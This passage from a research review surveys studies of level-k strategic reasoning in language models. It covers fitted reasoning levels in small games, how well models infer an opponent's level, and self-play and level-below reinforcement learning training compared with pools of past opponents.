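Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, fitted levels to the choices of six models in 15 small games, each played for 30 rounds. They allowed levels 0 to 3, with level 0 choosing at random, and fitted the data twice, once with level-below beliefs and once with the Poisson beliefs of the cognitive hierarchy. The table gives the average fitted levels, with and without a record of earlier rounds in the prompt:

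| Model | Level-below | Poisson | Level-below, with record | Poisson, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.75 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.68 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 1.23 |

The record raised every estimate, while letting a model discuss the game with a copy of itself lowered every estimate except DeepSeek's. The ranking depends on the assumed beliefs, because Llama comes first under one assumption and third under the other. Some games also can't be used to tell the levels apart. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that defects could be at any level above 0, and a model that cooperates out of politeness looks like a random player.

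*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms* avoids this with four games in which each level calls for a different move, up to level 9 or 10. In one, players ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and earn a large bonus for asking exactly two less than the opponent, so levels 0, 1 and 2 ask for 70, 68 and 66. The changed numbers also make it harder for a model to recall a published answer. When the prompt described the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro made exactly the right move in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54 percent because beyond level 4 it usually stopped one level short, although it calculated the individual best responses correctly.

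All four models did far worse in some games when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. They were right in 81 to 91 percent of trials in the modified Eleven-Twenty game, but in 10 to 18 percent in an all-pay auction and under 3 percent in a bargaining game. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) reports a similar gap in GPT-5.4, using a hide-and-seek game that works like penny-matching, with the seeker trying to match the hider. GPT-5.4 made the best choice in 52 of 54 decisions when the prompt included the opponent's true belief about its next move, but in only 36 when it had to estimate that belief. Both results suggest that a language model can respond to a known opponent more reliably than it can identify an unknown one.

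A fitted level can also reflect something other than reasoning. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights in the two-thirds guessing game. Larger models generally guessed lower, with two exceptions. The 3-billion model guessed 44.5 when Teo stored its weights with 8 bits each but about 0.9 with 4 bits, so coarser rounding moved it from near level 0 to level 10. The 32-billion model guessed 44.4 almost every time, which is less than one step of reasoning if level 0 guesses 50, but exactly two steps down from 100.

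Teo also used a game in which four players each divide 20 tokens between themselves and a shared pot. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, whereas the models' contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model kept contributing at all but one of the temperatures tested, even when the prompt announced the last round. Teo concludes that models retrieve a fixed level for each type of game and do not revise it during play. The results are good evidence of fixed behaviour but provide little evidence about levels, because a token in the pot returns only 0.4 to the player who gives it, so a selfish player at any level above 0 contributes nothing.

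### Training against earlier versions

The experiment closest to a level-below ladder is in an appendix by Xie and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the hide-and-seek game with reinforcement learning, in three blocks of 75 updates. Before each block, the current model played a frozen opponent to produce new training data, and the version from the previous block became the next frozen opponent. They rewarded the model for predicting the opponent's move and replying correctly, not for winning the match.

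The training did not reliably improve results against a program that models how its opponent learns. In the run that sampled more answers per question, the final model averaged −0.5 points per 50-round match as seeker and +2.0 as hider, and neither average differs clearly from zero. This is a weak test of level-k training because there were only three blocks, each with four matches per role, and exact best responses in this game would repeat every four levels anyway. Xie and colleagues also didn't train a version against a mixture of its predecessors.

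Training against varied opponents didn't guarantee a robust player either. In a separate run, the model trained on recorded games against six kinds of programmed opponent. It then earned 33 to 38 points per match against a simple program that repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss, but lost 9 to 18 points per match against GPT-5.4.

Several studies compare an opponent that improves with one that stays fixed:

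- Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a negotiation game by self-play against the current version. This improved scores on reasoning tests more than training against fixed Mistral or Gemini opponents did. For Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent.
- *MARSHAL* (2025) found that models trained against fixed expert opponents overfitted and did much worse in games outside their training.
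- Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, collected games between Qwen2-7B and a random player, a copy of itself, or a search program at six strengths. Training on the games against the copy gave the highest win rate against four test opponents.

The last of these amounts to one step of level-below training, because the copy was the untrained model and didn't change during the games. Equally strong opponents probably helped by producing a balance of good and bad moves. Against the strongest search program, the model won only 5 percent of the time, so it had few good moves to learn from.

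None of these three comparisons is between the latest version and a pool of past versions. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition between language-model players, describes a team that trained Qwen3-8B against opponents from different stages of training to avoid overfitting to one of them. The team found that training against several opponents was less stable, but the description gives no scores for the two approaches. *ECHO-2* (2026) shows why a pool might help. Reinforcement learning turned Qwen3-0.6B's average loss of 1.7 chips at poker against a language-model opponent into a gain of 1.2, but the model still lost to all three rule-based opponents.

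No published experiment appears to compare level-below with all-levels reinforcement learning for a language model under otherwise equal conditions. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) made a related comparison with a small card-playing agent and found that the agent's current version was a slightly better training opponent than a pool of saved versions. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most training methods for multi-player language games are limited to one game and often use rewards designed for it, so their results are hard to compare.

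One encouraging result comes from outside games. *IRIS* (2026) trains a model to prefer high-quality answers to those of its own previous version. Two passes over fresh answers from the latest version raised the model's average test score to 43.1, while five passes over the first set left it near 42.1. Replacing the frozen version can therefore raise scores more than training longer against the old one, although these answers don't compete with each other as players do.

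### A level 0 that already knows the game

Some findings from small agents should also apply to language models. The cycles in Tennis Coach come from the game's best responses, so any learner that finds those responses will repeat the same cycle. The poker result suggests that a language model trained against one opponent can still specialise too narrowly.

Unlike a random level-0 policy, however, a language model starts with what it has learned from text about games, strategy and human behaviour, which may include the published guessing-game experiments. Its first answer may already be a response to what people usually do. Further training also changes that answer. In Teo's shared-pot game, models trained to follow instructions began by contributing more than models that had only learned to predict text. A designer who uses a language model as level 0 therefore can't assume that level 2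 reasons two steps ahead of a naive player, because the level number only counts training steps.

This knowledge could make the lower levels more useful. In Hanabi, for example, a language model that has learned the rules might give sensible hints from the start, unlike a random partner, so the first learner could practise using them. It could also make the ladder less varied. If every level starts from the same language model, the levels are likely to share its weaknesses, and training against a library of them may prepare a learner poorly for an opponent without those weaknesses.
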